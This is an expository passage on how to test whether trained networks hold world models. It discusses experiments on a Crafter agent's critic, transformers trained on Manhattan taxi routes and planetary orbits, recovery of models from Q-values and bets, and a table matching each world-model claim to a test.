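Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements in an episode, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health. Its training method, PPO, also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward.

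The researchers took situations from 10,000 episodes, changed a few details of what the agent saw, and checked whether the critic ranked the resulting situations as an experienced player would. In the table, "chance" is the success rate for a random ranking.

| Knowledge tested | Expected ranking | Success | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond needs an iron pickaxe | Highest value when both are present | 96% | 25% |
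| Mining iron needs a stone pickaxe | Highest value when both are present | 88% | 25% |
| Only ripe plants are edible | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 99% | 50% |
| Water restores a thirsty agent | Water adds most value when health and internal water are low | 82% | At most 25% |
| Food restores a hungry agent | Cows add most value when health and internal food are low | 83% | At most 25% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude from the diamond result that the critic has learned the rule for collecting diamonds, but a critic that hasn't learned the rule could produce the same ranking. For example, a critic that always adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe, whether or not the other is present, would also give the highest value to the situation with both, even though it values a diamond just as much when the agent can't mine it. A better test would check whether the pickaxe increases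 the value the critic gives to the diamond. The water and food tests make comparisons of this kind, so they are stronger evidence that the critic combines information correctly.

Even a critic that passes the better test may not predict what happens next. During training, rewards followed situations with both a diamond and a suitable pickaxe, and a table with four entries could store that pattern. The experiment also can't show how the critic represents the rule internally, because it only edits the critic's input and reads its output. Although the critic guides PPO's training, the policy chooses the agent's actions. In the terms used here, the results support attributing some knowledge of the world to the critic, but they don't show that the agent uses an encoded model.

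The agent's deaths in lava show how hard it is to infer foresight from actions. It ended 69% of the 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. Death in lava carried no penalty, whereas starving carried a penalty of 0.1 for each point of health lost. In 99% of these cases, the agent's food, water or energy was already at 2 out of 9 or lower. The agent might have predicted that its health was about to fall, but a reflex to enter lava when supplies are low would produce the same behaviour. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not do this.

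### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that a network can pass the usual tests for a world model without having a coherent one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on taxi trips in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The networks almost always produced turns that the streets allowed, and probes could usually recover the current intersection from their activations.

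Checking that a network proposes legal turns is a weak test, because many intersections allow the same turns. Similarly, a robot that always pushes never makes an illegal move at the sticky door, even if it doesn't track whether the door is open. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared pairs of partial routes. If two routes with the same destination have reached the same intersection, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. If they have reached different intersections, it should accept some continuation for one that it rejects for the other.

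The taxi networks often failed these tests. When the researchers drew the map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. The networks also reached their destinations much less often when the researchers forced them to take detours. Networks trained on random wandering had more coherent maps than those trained on efficient trips, probably because efficient trips leave out many possible turns. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games did well on the tests, but the one trained on championship games did not.

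This doesn't contradict the recovery theorem. Legal next turns are immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect competence at immediate outcomes need not reveal any transition probabilities. Reaching a destination takes longer, but it is still a goal of depth one, and their theorem gives no useful guarantee at that depth.

The theorem would also constrain a taxi network that accepted suitable goals. Suppose a left turn at intersection A leads to B, and an observer asks the network to bet on whether it does and then to make the turn. This goal has a depth of three, like a bet on a single push. Only one of the two bets can win, and it is certain to, so any agent with a failure rate below 1 must choose correctly. If the network bet correctly on every turn at every intersection, the observer could draw the real map.

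A network whose bets implied an impossible street would therefore have a failure rate of 1 on at least one of these goals. The taxi networks' difficulty with detours is consistent with this, since it shows they were much less competent than their ordinary trips suggested. But the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, because they accept only destinations, not bets. The experiment undermines the inference that a network has a world model because it does well on ordinary trips, but the theorem never supported that inference.

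### Predicting orbits without finding the force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied a different kind of failure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate. They then trained it further on a few examples to report the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's laws, it should have needed little extra training to learn this.

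The forces the network reported were inaccurate. Formulas fitted to them didn't match Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems. In a related test on Othello, networks tended to treat different boards as similar if the boards allowed the same next moves.

The orbital network can predict motion, so in one sense it does have a model of the dynamics. In fact, its input contains most of what it needs to calculate a planet's acceleration. If x(t) is the planet's position at time t, and observations are one unit of time apart, the acceleration is approximately

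x(t + 1) − 2x(t) + x(t − 1).

The force is this acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. The network may therefore have had the information needed to compute the force, even though the transfer test shows that it didn't have the force in a form it could readily reuse. A network can predict an orbit by continuing a familiar curve, without using a general law that also applies to new tasks.

The recovery theorem doesn't cover this network either, because the network only makes predictions about planets and can't act on them. The experimental result is more relevant to the earlier question of whether training produces a shared model or many separate rules. It is evidence that even excellent predictions on one task can come from a solution that is hard to reuse on another.

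### Applying recovery methods to trained networks

No one appears to have published results from running the recovery algorithm of Richens and colleagues, or Nayebi's betting procedure, on a deep network trained without a model or on a language-model agent. The experiments by Richens and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, including the maze, used agents that plan with an explicit model. Nayebi suggests that threshold bets are a promising way to study frontier agents, but the work is theoretical. Khetarpal and colleagues used language models, but asked them directly to predict the results of actions instead of inferring predictions from the models' choices.

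The closest experiment, by Letcher and colleagues, recovered dynamics from the Q-values of deep networks. Besides the simulated arm, they studied a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They trained one agent with four goals about the car's position and another with four goals about its velocity, then recovered a model from each. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same model.

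The shared errors may have a common source, such as similar training or the recovery method itself. If each agent had learned the true dynamics imperfectly, one might expect their errors to differ. The method fits a new model to the agent's Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, its starting guess affects the result whenever more than one model fits. Running the method on an untrained agent's Q-values would serve as a control. But the earlier finding that better agents gave more accurate models suggests that most of the information came from the agents.

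This method needs Q-values and doesn't cover partial observability, so it isn't suited to most language-model agents, but the bets would be. For a simulated web shop with 20 uncertain transitions, an observer could find each switching point in about seven bets of 100 tries. The observer needs only the agent's first action in each bet, so repeating each bet 30 times to allow for random answers would take 4,200 queries. Checking that the agent was competent enough for the theorem to apply would take much longer, because the agent would have to carry out the bets. Even without this check, comparing the recovered probabilities with the simulator's true ones would be informative.

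### Matching each claim to a test

Each sense of "has a world model" needs a different test. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of doors that differ in stickiness. At each new door, the network gets 10 to 50 practice pushes and then has to bet on the next ten. The table covers the five senses defined earlier and the popular claim about trying out decisions.

| Claim about the network | Supporting result | Result that would count against it |
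|---|---|---|
| It mirrors the doors | Its internal state after practice varies systematically with stickiness | Its internal state is unrelated to stickiness |
| An observer can usefully attribute a model to it | A stickiness fitted to half its bets at a door predicts the other half better than its general betting habits do | The fitted stickiness adds nothing to the prediction |
| Its model is recoverable | It switches bets at about 3 when a push works 30% of the time, and at about 7 when a push works 70% of the time | It has no clear switching point, or one unrelated to the door |
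| It encodes a model | A linear probe reads the stickiness of new doors, and does better than on an untrained network or on the raw record of pushes | The probe does no better than these controls |
| It uses the model | Replacing its "30%" activations with "70%" ones moves its switching point from 3 to 7 | The switching point stays at 3, or the bets become erratic |
| It tries out possible futures | Before betting, it represents the likely results of both bets, and changing either result changes its choice accordingly | It bets equally well when researchers block those representations |

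The encoding test is informative only if the number of practice pushes varies between doors. If every door gets 20 pushes, the share that succeeded is the number of openings divided by 20, which a linear probe could calculate from the raw record. When the number varies, the probe would have to divide openings by pushes, which it can't do exactly because it only computes a weighted sum.

Negative results need careful interpretation. The first linear probes failed on Othello-GPT because the researchers were looking for black and white instead of ownership. An intervention can fail because a later layer undoes the edit, as also happened in Othello-GPT. Recovery can fail for an agent that encodes the probabilities correctly but plans badly, and Richens and colleagues accept that probing might succeed in such a case. Recovery can also succeed where probing fails, as it would for the lookup table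 whose bets are all perfect.
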